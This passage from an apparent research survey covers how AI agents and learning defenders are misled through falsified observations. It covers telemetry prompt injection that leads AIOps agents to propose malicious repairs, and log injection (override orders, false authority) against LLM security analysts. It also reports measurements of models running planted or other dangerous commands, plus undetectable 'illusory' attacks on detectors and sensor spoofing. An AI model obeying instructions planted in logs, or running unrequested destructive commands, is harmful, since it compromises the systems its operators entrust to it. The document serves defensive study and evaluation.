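The researchers ran the attack on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and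 the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the log entries made no sense. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The success rate by application was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel site. On the hotel site, the planted text could appear only inside web addresses, whose encoding garbled it. In the shop, only 5.5% of the attacker's requests left any planted text in the telemetry, but that was usually enough for the attack to succeed.

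The attack also worked without an alert. When Pasquini and colleagues ran the most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, as if the agent were making a routine check, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

These figures are for proposed repairs, so an engineer who reviews each proposal could still stop the attack. But the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the explanation, although the planted text had not mentioned it. A reviewer would see a correct detail that outsiders would not normally know.

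### Why general filters miss the attack

Companies and researchers have built filters that scan text for prompt injection before a language model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line of the agents' input. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against adaptive attackers, caught 15%. None of the filters flagged any harmless text.

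In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini explain that the attack differs too much from the ones the filters learned to recognise. The agents were also better at resisting familiar attacks. When the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known prompt-injection phrases, in the setting that was otherwise easiest to attack, none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the trials and ignored it in most of the others.

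*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a filter. On its own, a language model with 14 billion parameters caught 25% of 200 hostile examples in security logs. With NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that adds separate checks before and after the main model's answer, the detection rate rose to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. The median delay rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds.

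The two results are compatible because the examples were very different. Koutidis and colleagues took harmful requests from public collections and embedded them in log entries, sometimes disguised. Their filter separates entries that describe an event from entries that contain an attacker's instructions. A false statement about why a server is failing looks like a description, so such a filter is unlikely to block it.

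### AIOpsShield

Neither the agents nor the filters could reliably recognise the planted text, so Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text whether or not it looks suspicious. It relies on three features of telemetry. An application produces a limited range of entries, which the defender can list in advance. Most entries have a fixed structure, so a program can separate the fields. And according to Pasquini and colleagues, diagnosing a fault seldom requires the text that users typed.

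AIOpsShield prepares for each application before the agent starts work:

1. It explores the application and sends it many requests containing a unique marker, much as the attack tool does with its planted text.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that outsiders can write to.
3. It creates a template for each such entry, which identifies the outsiders' fields. For loosely structured entries, a language model writes the template, and a program tests it with random text and sends it back for correction if it fails.

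Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the outsiders' text with a placeholder. For example, an invented username in a failed login becomes "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can see that one name caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original logs.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To test whether the missing text affected normal work, they ran a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, a standard set of simulated faults. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

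#### How far the tests go

The test of normal performance is narrow because its twelve tasks involve only two faults, a wrongly configured port and an unregistered database user. Both are setup errors, so they have little to do with what visitors typed. Without AIOpsShield, the agent failed five of the tasks every time, so cleaning could not have made its results on those tasks worse.

Some faults can be diagnosed only from what a user typed. Suppose a shop's search page crashes whenever a query contains an apostrophe. If placeholders replace the queries, the agent can see that certain searches crash the page, but not what those searches have in common. Pasquini and colleagues reply that engineers can still inspect the original logs, but this helps only if the agent hands over the problem instead of guessing. They also say their approach would not suit tasks such as answering questions from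 web pages, where the agent needs the untrusted text.

No one has yet reported a test of AIOpsShield against an attacker who knows how it works. The perfect result came from repeating the original attacks. The attack tool and the defence use the same software to find places where outsiders can insert text, so the attacks were likely to use places that the defence had already found. A real attacker might find others, perhaps in a feature that the search missed or in an entry added by a later software update.

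Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely if the defender prepares thoroughly. The defender can read the application's source code and add entry points by hand, while an attacker knows at most as much and usually less. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how carefully each company does this work. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically written templates may not fit every input and recommend checking them by hand. They add that some applications may produce entries with no structure to match, and that AIOpsShield cannot help if an attacker installs a malicious tool or corrupts another source that the agent reads.

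### When the outsider's text is the evidence

Removing outsiders' text is much harder to justify when the agent's job is to detect attacks. If someone types database commands into a login form, those commands are the evidence of an attempted break-in, and an agent that sees only "User#12" has lost it. Manivannan and Alharthi therefore treat suppressing such text as a failure in itself.

The alternative is to keep the text but mark it as untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the role of a security analyst. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, and the researchers added text to those 120 to make the attack look harmless. They tried four kinds of text:

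- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note supposedly from a security manager
- an imitation of the log's own structure, followed by a harmless verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

They combined these with four ways of presenting the logs, which gave 48 tests. The basic version simply passed the entries to the model. The second put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions. The third also removed suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the tags but limited the model's answers to fixed options.

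| Defence | False authority, classification | Imitated structure, summary | False authority, recommended response | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 34% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 15% | 75% | 11% | 17.3% |
| Tags and keyword removal | 22% | 27% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the attack succeeded. Tags helped greatly against false claims of authority but much less with summaries. In the unprotected summaries, the model usually left the attack out or played it down. It almost never called an attack harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every success.

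The averages make the defences look stronger than they are, because direct orders rarely worked and disguised ones never did, even without a defence. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the attacks' average success rate falls from about 51% with no defence to 24% with fixed answers. In classification, false authority also succeeded more often with fixed answers than with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model had accepted the claim before it chose from the fixed options.

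How much these rates matter depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants an AIOps agent to make one harmful repair can keep trying until it works, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to get every entry past the analyst. If an intrusion leaves five entries and the model judges each independently, a 68% success rate per entry gives about a 15% chance of hiding all five, and a 33% rate gives only a 0.4% chance. The real chance could be much higher, because mistakes on similar entries are probably related.

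Manivannan and Alharthi propose a stricter form of marking that separates the fields the cloud provider generates from those a client supplies. Their design would shorten the client's fields, neutralise any special characters in them, and place these fields in a region that the agent's instructions identify as data. The program that groups events into sessions would never read the client's fields directly. So far their prototype applies the separation only when grouping events, and they have not tested whether the full design resists planted text.

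Another option is to keep only the text that affects what a command does. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a language-model system that traces attacks through logged commands, which an intruder could pad with misleading words. The paper proposes using program analysis to remove the parts of a command that have no effect, and comparing the rest with the attack path found so far. This could preserve evidence that a placeholder would hide, but it works only for text that a computer runs.

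### Limiting what the agent can do

A defender who cannot keep false text away from the agent can still limit the damage. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how much damage is possible when an agent can run any command. The test used 42 logs and similar records on Amazon's cloud service, 32 with a planted command and 10 without. Eight models investigated them, five times each, under three sets of instructions. The test system intercepted every command that would have changed anything.

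The first column of the table shows how often the model tried to run the planted command when it was allowed to fix problems, and the second shows how often it tried when it was told only to report them. The other two columns show how often it tried to run any dangerous command while it was allowed to fix problems.

| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, report only | Any dangerous command, attacked logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
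|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Noticing an attack did not always make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command. But it tried other dangerous commands in 19% of trials, and in none with harmless logs, so the false text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected more attacks, and it tried dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs, so those commands may have had little to do with the attacks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted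 command and then ran the rest. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, a method the paper calls brittle.

Commercial filters did no better here than in the AIOps study. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted commands and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log.

Instructing the agent to report rather than act stopped nearly all the planted commands for every model except Llama, but it rules out automatic repair. Shah recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring a person to approve changes, and checking each command before it runs. These measures don't depend on detecting the attack, but they don't protect an agent whose only output is a summary, like the analyst that Pandey and Bhujang misled.

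Koutidis and colleagues built a system in which the agent responds automatically, but only by choosing from a list of six actions, such as blocking a network address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and supplying the target. The agent cannot write commands. A separate program checks the format of the target and writes the command from a template. An attacker who wanted the agent to add a new software source would find no such action on the list, unless the operator had prepared a script for it.

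Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can still influence which action the agent chooses and what it targets. A format check can confirm that a network address is valid, but not that it belongs to the attacker rather than a customer. False evidence could therefore lead the system to shut out its own users.

### False numbers and real errors

Cleaning removes an outsider's words but leaves the rest of the entry unchanged. Outsiders don't type disk readings, so AIOpsShield would pass on a false reading as trustworthy. Its marker is text, so it may also miss fields where a visitor can enter only a number.

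A flood of real events is even harder to remove. In the AIOps study, more than 100 failed requests within a minute set off the alert, and those failures were real. Removing the planted explanation still leaves the agent to explain a surge of errors that an attacker caused. In the trials with ordinary prompt injection, agents that ignored the planted text usually blamed something related to those errors, so the attacker's traffic shaped the diagnosis even though the text had no effect.

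An attacker could exploit this by making a healthy component look faulty or by sending bad requests from an address that many customers share. Pasquini and colleagues did not test such an attack. They counted only whether the agent proposed the repair in the planted text, so their perfect result with AIOpsShield does not show that the agents understood the cause of the errors. They claim the defence works against text that outsiders insert, and they recommend combining it with other protections against stronger attackers.

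Monitoring the telemetry system itself could catch some false numbers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker falsely reports that secure libraries failed and that a malicious one succeeded, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The false reports need not contain any suspicious text.

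One proposal is to run three checks before the agent reads the telemetry. The first compares the events that each program sent with those that the central system received, to find any that were lost or changed along the way. The second looks for a single customer or source that accounts for most of the results, such as 90% of a tool's reported failures. The third reviews changes to the rules for interpreting telemetry, because an attacker could redefine an error code as a success without altering any events.

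The paper argues for these checks but does not test them, and each has an obvious gap. Comparing events sent and received cannot detect an event that was already false when the program sent it. An attacker with many accounts could keep each account's share of the reports small. The review of rule changes works only if the attacker cannot also alter the record of those changes.

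## Which attacks on observations are realistic

An attacker can mislead an agent by editing the data it receives, or by acting in the world so that accurate sensors give a false impression. Most experiments on reinforcement learning assume that the attacker can edit the data. Security researchers disagree about how often a real attacker could do so, and the answer affects which defences are worth building. For example, a digital signature can reveal that someone altered a log after a computer wrote it, but it doesn't help when the log accurately records what an intruder did to look harmless.

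The dispute is sharpest in network defence, where the agent's opponent is also the person with most reason to falsify its data.

### Editing what a network defender sees

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained agents to defend an emulated network of 32 nodes (computers) and 48 links. An intruder holds three nodes at the start and spreads towards a critical server. The defender observes 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). The node bits come from a detection system that finds 90% of compromised nodes and raises no false alarms. At each step the defender can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing.

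Without interference, the defenders always kept the server safe. One using a variant of DQN saved 21 nodes, and one using A3C, which learns a policy directly, saved 20.

Han and colleagues then let the attacker falsify data while the agents trained. They consider such poisoning a real danger because a deployed defender would keep learning from new data. In the first attack, the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those that most increased the agent's training error. This could significantly delay learning, but the agent still found the best actions.

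At every step of the second attack, the attacker hid one compromised node and marked one clean node as compromised, choosing the two that would most lower the agent's estimate of its best action. The average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent. The attacker could falsify every observation but only one reward in twenty, so these results don't show that false observations are inherently worse than false rewards.

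An attacker would need access to many nodes to choose freely among all of them, so Han and colleagues also tested one that could hide only two particular nodes and falsely accuse only two others. The defenders still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker chose the false readings with its own network instead of the defender's. Limiting the attack to the first three steps of each episode weakened it but did not stop it.

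This restricted attack is partly realistic. The attacker could hide only two nodes, both of which it had held from the start, and an intruder with full control of a computer may be able to stop it from reporting the intrusion. Making a clean computer look compromised is harder, because the intruder would have to break into the detection system or trigger a false alarm about that computer. Han and colleagues represent both hiding a compromised computer and making a clean one look compromised as a change to one bit, and do not model how the attacker makes that change.

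#### Reversing the attacker's changes

The same group's next study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the whole network. The network had 100 nodes, of which the attacker could see 34 in one version and 51 in the other. The attacker trained its own agent on the visible part and used that agent to choose the false readings. The attacks generally did more damage when the attacker could see more of the network.

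In the 2018 study, the researchers had tried a simple countermeasure, which raised positive rewards by 5% to encourage the agent to stick with actions that already seemed good. It helped on the small network but worked poorly on the larger one. They replaced it with what they call inversion defence. The attacker looks for false readings that make the agent's best action seem worse, so the defender looks for changes that make it seem better:

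1. It takes a possibly falsified observation and finds the action with the highest estimated value.
2. It reverses the reading of each node in turn and recalculates that action's value.
3. It keeps the few reversals that raise the value most, and trains on the corrected record, with or without the original.

The defender does not need to know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify. Against the strongest attack, with two hidden and two falsely accused nodes at each step, the defence reduced how often the critical server was compromised from almost 100% of runs to less than 30% on average. It helped whether the defender assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind. When there was no attack, the agent usually still learned the best strategy. However, training became much slower because the defender has to check every node.

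Inversion defence has no independent evidence about the network. It starts from the action that looks best in the falsified observation and assumes the attacker used a particular rule to falsify it. An attacker who knew the defence could look for false readings that cause it to correct the wrong nodes. The study did not test such an attacker.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Measuring the Efficacy of Black-Box Attacks against Autonomous Reinforcement-Learning-based Cybersecurity Tools* also found that poisoned data and manipulated rewards could make a learning agent that recommends how to map a network less effective. Such results show what happens once an attacker has access to the data, but not how likely an attacker is to get that access.

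### Behaving like an ordinary user

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, argue that this kind of access is unrealistic, and cite both of Han and colleagues' studies as examples of work that assumes it. A network defender's observations come from logs, databases and traffic records, which ordinary security measures such as encryption can protect. An intruder powerful enough to rewrite them would probably not start by trying to fool the defending agent.

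They expect attackers to influence the observations indirectly, by acting on computers they have already compromised. All the resulting records would be accurate, but they could mislead the defender. An intruder could copy files between computers as employees do, so that the theft of one important file looks like routine work. The intruder could also replace programs on a compromised computer with fakes, so that legitimate users' actions fail and the defender sees a surge of errors.

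Such an attacker must first work out which observation ô would most mislead the defender, and existing methods for attacking neural networks can help with that. The attacker must then find actions that would produce ô. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose writing the attacker's possible behaviour as a program that makes random choices, so that each run x has a known probability. Statistical software can then estimate p(x | ô), the probability of each run given that the defender observed ô. The attacker picks a likely run and carries it out.

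#### The 10-node experiment

Their software framework, FARLAND, lets researchers train network defenders against this kind of deception. In the main example, an intruder tries to steal a sensitive file from a network of 10 computers. The defender sees how many file transfers, remote logins, web requests and scans come from each computer, and how many failures and content searches each one reports. It can isolate a computer, or move it to a decoy network where the intruder will find only a fake file. The defender earns more reward for trapping the intruder than for isolating it, and is penalised for acting against computers that are behaving normally.

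The researchers first trained defenders against an intruder that used only known attack techniques. They tried three learning algorithms with various settings. The best defenders learned to let the intruder win in the decoy network, and their average reward approached 1. Some of the others usually let the intruder take the real file.

The researchers then trained a defender using one of the algorithms with the same settings as before, but let the intruder mix normal-looking actions into its attack. The intruder now stole the real file most of the time, and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) conclude in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that such defenders are vulnerable even to simple deception because they have learned to play only one game.

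The experiment shows that an attacker can do serious harm without editing any data, but it leaves the cause of the failure unclear. Normal-looking activity makes an intruder harder to recognise even when it is not chosen to mislead the agent. A comparison with an intruder that added the same amount of normal activity at random would have separated the effect of deliberate deception from that of the extra activity alone. The defender also trained against the deceptive intruder from the start, so the result does not show how a defender that had already learned a good policy would cope. Molina-Markham and colleagues tested no defence and list protection against such attacks as future work.

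#### How much ordinary security can prevent

The argument that direct tampering is unrealistic is strongest for data produced outside the computers the intruder controls. Encryption and signatures protect a record only after a trustworthy program has written it. An intruder who controls the computer that writes the record can give false content a valid signature. FARLAND avoids this problem by assuming that the intruder cannot compromise the switches or the network's central controller. It can also collect data with a monitor that runs beneath the computers' own operating systems. A company that relies on monitoring software inside each computer has less protection.

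Outsiders can also influence records without compromising any computer, as the attacks on language-model agents through failed web requests showed. An attacker can therefore have some influence over the records without being able to edit all of them. An intruder can falsify what the computers it controls report, and can influence records elsewhere by causing real events.

In *WIP*, a work in progress on steering autonomous defenders, Burbano analyses the intermediate case, where an attacker has compromised part of the defending agent. Burbano aims to identify which parts would give the attacker the greatest advantage. A company could then protect those parts first. The published summary gives no results yet.

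Attackers who act through real events do not always succeed. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, studied a learning system that allocates staff time to inspecting security alerts, so that the queue does not grow out of control. They modelled attacker and defender as players in a game and showed that some inspection policies can be robust against any strategy the attacker uses. The defender's task here, keeping up with alerts regardless of who caused them, is much narrower than deciding which computers to isolate.

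### Why a small change is the wrong limit for network data

The defences that make a policy ignore small changes assume that the attacker can shift every reading a little in either direction. Neither model of a network attacker fits this assumption.

In Han and colleagues' network, the smallest possible change to a node's reading is a switch between "clean" and "compromised". If exactly three of the 32 nodes are compromised, an attacker who makes one of them look clean and one clean node look compromised has 3 × 29 = 87 false observations to choose from. A policy that chose the same action for all 87 would be immune to this attack but nearly useless, because the right action depends on which nodes are compromised.

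FARLAND's defender observes counts, which the attacker can change more easily in one direction than the other. Suppose a computer normally makes 20 remote logins an hour. An intruder who controls it can easily add 200 more, but can reduce the count only by stopping legitimate users from logging in. Limiting the attacker to a change of, say, two logins in either direction would allow reductions that the intruder may be unable to make and rule out larger increases that it could easily make.

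A better perturbation set would contain the observations that the intruder can produce from the computers it controls. This set grows as the intruder spreads, so a defender who acts early also limits later deception. Neither of Han and colleagues' studies models this growth.

### A recent defender designed for manipulated telemetry

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents a defender called C-MADF and explicitly models an attacker who manipulates telemetry. The attacker controls at most a fraction κ of the telemetry channels, and can change their readings by up to ε and delay them by up to Δ. It can also add a limited share of false records to the historical data. At least one source always remains trustworthy, and the attacker cannot reach the defending software.

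C-MADF learns from past telemetry which events cause which others. It uses this causal model to restrict the order of its actions, so it cannot respond to an initial alert by shutting something down before gathering evidence. Two policies then assess each case, one aimed at stopping threats and the other at preventing disruptive action that the evidence does not justify. If their assessments differ strongly, a person decides.

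The design addresses the realistic danger that false telemetry could provoke a defender into disrupting its own network, but the reported results do not show how well it does this. They come from CICIoT2023, a public dataset of normal and hostile traffic from internet-connected devices. C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors, and caught 96.1% of attacks. One figure caption mentions manipulated telemetry, but the paper describes no procedure for adding it to the data and gives no results for different values of ε, κ or Δ.

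The share of C-MADF's alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are. The reported share is 99.7%, but the reported rates imply that roughly 85% of the test cases were attacks. If only one case in a hundred were an attack, the same rates would make the share about 35%.

The paper also proves that manipulation can change the rate of false alarms by at most the total variation distance between normal telemetry before and after the manipulation. This bound can be useless even for tiny changes. If a reading is always a whole number and the attacker adds 0.1 to it, the two distributions do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any rate of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not a worst-case guarantee, and call for tests with live traffic and human attackers.

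### Physical sensors

Physical systems provide clear cases of both kinds of attack. Stuxnet edited the data directly to hide sabotage it was carrying out through controllers it had already taken over. This supports part of the MITRE and NSA argument, since the attackers did not begin by deceiving the control system. It also shows why an attacker with that much access might still want to falsify observations, because an operator who saw the true pressures could have stopped the attack.

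An attacker can spoof satellite navigation without access to the victim's computers. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, and many civilian receivers do not check who sent them. An attacker nearby can transmit slightly stronger imitations and gradually change their timing. A team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this method in 2013 by steering a yacht off course while its instruments showed it sailing straight ahead. Signing the receiver's output would not have helped, because the receiver was working as designed.

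The false position can end up far from the true one, so a defence against small errors is of limited use. A check for sudden jumps also fails if the position changes gradually. Comparing the position with readings from independent sensors, such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, is more promising. But these sensors drift over time, so a slow enough attack may stay within the error that the vehicle has to tolerate.

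An attacker who cannot get into a car's computer can still put a printed pattern or a misleading object in front of the car's camera. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, while an attack computed for one digital image does not.

A lidar times the return of its laser pulses, so an attacker with a suitable laser can send pulses that look like reflections from an object that isn't there. The malware described earlier, hidden in the lidar's software, could produce similar false objects or remove real ones. The laser needs a line of sight to one vehicle, while malicious software could reach a whole fleet through an update. Signed software would help against the malware but not against the laser.

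#### From a false reading to a crash

An attack that fools a sensor may not make the vehicle or robot fail, so its success rate on single images is a poor guide to how often it would cause a crash. Suppose a car drives on only if its camera misses a pedestrian in ten successive frames, and a printed pattern hides the pedestrian in 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The true figure could be much higher, because successive frames show the pattern from almost the same angle. It could also be close to zero if a lidar detects the pedestrian.

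Two of the studies described earlier do measure the behaviour of the whole system. One tested the SHIFT attack in a driving simulator, and the other showed replayed camera images to a simulated robot arm. But in both, the experimenters replaced the images inside the system, which a person standing in front of the camera could not do.

The simulated robot that won by lying on the ground is better evidence for attacks through the world, because its opponent's sensors were accurate. But its designers trained it over many games against a fixed opponent, and few attackers could practise that often on a real car or factory robot, though they might be able to if they bought a copy.

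The table compares the attacks by the access they need. The last column lists evidence that could expose each attack, although none of it is certain to.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the agent may observe | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit stored or transmitted records | The storage or the connection | Almost anything | Signatures made by a trustworthy source |
| Falsify a compromised computer's reports | That computer | False reports about that computer | Traffic records from elsewhere |
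| Imitate ordinary users | A compromised computer or account | Accurate records of misleading behaviour | The purpose or pattern of the behaviour |
| Replay a plant's readings | The controllers or sensors | A consistent but outdated story | Active testing, or an independent sensor |
| Transmit false navigation signals | A radio transmitter within range | A position that drifts from the truth | Motion sensors |
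| Place a pattern in front of a camera | Part of the scene | A large change in part of the image | Another kind of sensor |

### Testing whether the results carry over

Experiments with small input changes show that a policy can perform well under normal conditions and still depend on details that an attacker could exploit. This finding carries over to real attacks, but the size of the damage and the value of a defence carry over only if a real attacker can produce similar observations.

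Evidence from deployed agents is scarce. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) were still proposing a route towards agents that could automate important steps in network defence. Researchers therefore have to rely on simulations, and how a simulation generates observations largely determines which attacks are possible in it.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice from a workshop of 25 specialists held in November 2025. It warns against "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but a real network cannot, such as a direct statement that a computer is compromised. Han and colleagues' node bits are close to magic observations, although their detector misses some intrusions. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the output of real monitoring tools, as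 the Cyberwheel simulator does. To falsify an observation in such a simulator, an attacker would have to cause a false alarm in a tool instead of changing a bit.

They also advise against relying on attackers that follow a fixed strategy. In their view, average reward is a poor measure of success because an agent can get a high reward without defending the network well. They recommend also recording what happens to the network, such as which computers the attacker reaches, and repeating the training several times from different random starting points.

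Researchers could build on FARLAND's method to test directly whether the results carry over. They would first compute the most damaging false observation, with no restriction on how the attacker produces it. They would then give an attacker control of a few computers in a network running real software and have it make the defender's observation as close to the computed one as its actions allow. If the defender fails against the computed observation but not against the one the attacker achieves, the original result is weak evidence about real attacks. Comparing this attacker with an intruder that performs the same amount of normal activity at random would show how much of the damage comes from deliberate deception.

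Tests on realistic networks are slow. FARLAND can emulate a network of computers running real programs, but a game with 10 computers took ten minutes on average, and one with 100 could take more than two hours. Training in the 10-computer experiment lasted about 120,000 games, which would take over two years at ten minutes each if they ran one after another. Researchers can train both sides in a fast simulation and use the realistic network only for the final test, but the agents then have to work outside the simulation they learned in. Hicks and colleagues describe a British defence programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, with some success after a great deal of engineering. A deceptive attacker would also have to work on a realistic system before its success in simulation could count as evidence of a realistic threat.

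## Whether agents notice false data and act on it

An attacker who can falsify an agent's observations may still fail if the agent notices and acts on it. The agent can notice only if false observations differ in some way from genuine ones, and a careful attacker can sometimes remove every difference. Language-model agents often meet cruder falsehoods, which contradict things they already know, but they sometimes repeat a falsehood even after spotting the contradiction.

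### Lies that no test can reveal

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) work out when an attack is impossible to detect. Let h be a history of observations and actions, without the rewards. An attack is *perfectly illusory* if it changes what really happens but leaves the probability of every history the same:

P(h | attack) = P(h | no attack) for every h.

Any test the agent runs on its history then raises an alarm exactly as often with the attack as without it. A test that gives false alarms in 3% of runs without an attack will catch 3% of attacks, and collecting more data doesn't help.

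Suppose a signal turns red or green at random each second, with equal probability, and an agent earns a point for naming the colour. The agent sees the signal only through a camera and does not see its score. An attacker who swaps the two colours in the camera's images makes the agent wrong every time, but the images still show red and green at random with equal probability, so the agent cannot detect the swap.

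If the signal is green 70% of the time, an attacker who always swaps the colors would show green only 30% of the time, and the agent would soon notice. To stay hidden, the attacker must also show green 70% of the time. The most harmful way is to show green whenever the signal is red, and red in three sevenths of the cases where it is green. The agent is then right 40% of the time. If the signal is green 90% of the time, the most harmful hidden attack still leaves the agent right 80% of the time. An undetectable attacker can therefore do less harm when honest observations are more predictable. If a machine always starts in the same state and every action has one certain result, any false observation reveals the attack.

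Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks for four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the attacker first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting position, which is equally likely because the starting positions are symmetric. The attacker then ignores the real cart and simulates how the imaginary one would respond to the agent's actions. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. A secret test signal like those used against replay attacks would not expose this attacker, because the simulated readings respond to every command.

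### What detectors and people caught

Perfect attacks exist only in some systems, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained an attacker to balance harming the agent against avoiding detection. The attacker earns reward when the agent does badly and loses reward when a false observation differs from what the normal physics would produce from the previous false observation and the agent's action.

Their detector is a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. It flags an episode if any prediction is too far off, with the threshold set to give about 3% false alarms. The table gives the agent's average score and the share of episodes flagged. The ordinary attack is a learned attacker of the kind used in ATLA, trained only to do harm.

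| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 / 3.1% | 9 / 99.7% | 9 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 97.7% | −1,170 / 4.9% | −1,205 / 3.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 97.1% | −179 / 4.7% | 6 / 3.3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3.4% | −762 / 95.6% | −158 / 3.5% | 679 / 3.2% |

Ordinary attacks are easy to detect because they make objects appear to jump in impossible ways. Avoiding detection barely weakens an attack in CartPole but weakens it more in the two robot tasks. The perfect attack did little damage in Hopper, perhaps because the robot's foot moves much the same way whatever the agent observes.

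The detector measures almost the same quantity the learned attacker was trained to keep small, so the detector's failure is not surprising. In a later version of the work, a more advanced detector that accumulates evidence over time also flagged learned illusory attacks less often than ordinary attacks.

People also could not tell learned illusory attacks from normal operation. Ten graduate students watched a video of the normal CartPole and Pendulum systems, then judged whether short clips showed the same systems. They called 81% of the clips with ordinary attacks suspicious, but only 32% of those with illusory attacks, close to the 34% for unattacked clips. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the students might have noticed more in longer ones.

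Two older defences, random noise and training against a learned attacker, reduced the damage only slightly. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend *reality feedback*, which means protecting some observations so that an attacker cannot change them. For this to work, the protected observation has to be informative and the agent has to learn to rely on it. In a CartPole test with the learned illusory attack, an ordinary agent that could see the true position of the pole but not of the cart lasted only 10 steps out of 500, while an agent trained against such attacks lasted 182. The trained agent lasted only 16 steps when it could see the true position of the cart but not of the pole.

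### Fourteen language models with false tool results

A language model's own knowledge can act as a protected observation, because an attacker who falsifies a search result cannot change what the model learned in training. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a study from September 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how much use agents make of this knowledge. They tested 14 models with three tools:

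- **Web search:** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- **Sub-agent:** Agents asked a second language model to summarise papers or novels. The summary contained one false claim in place of a true one. For instance, it described the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
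- **Code:** Agents ran programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Every number in the output was too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and half of the problems also had the sign reversed.

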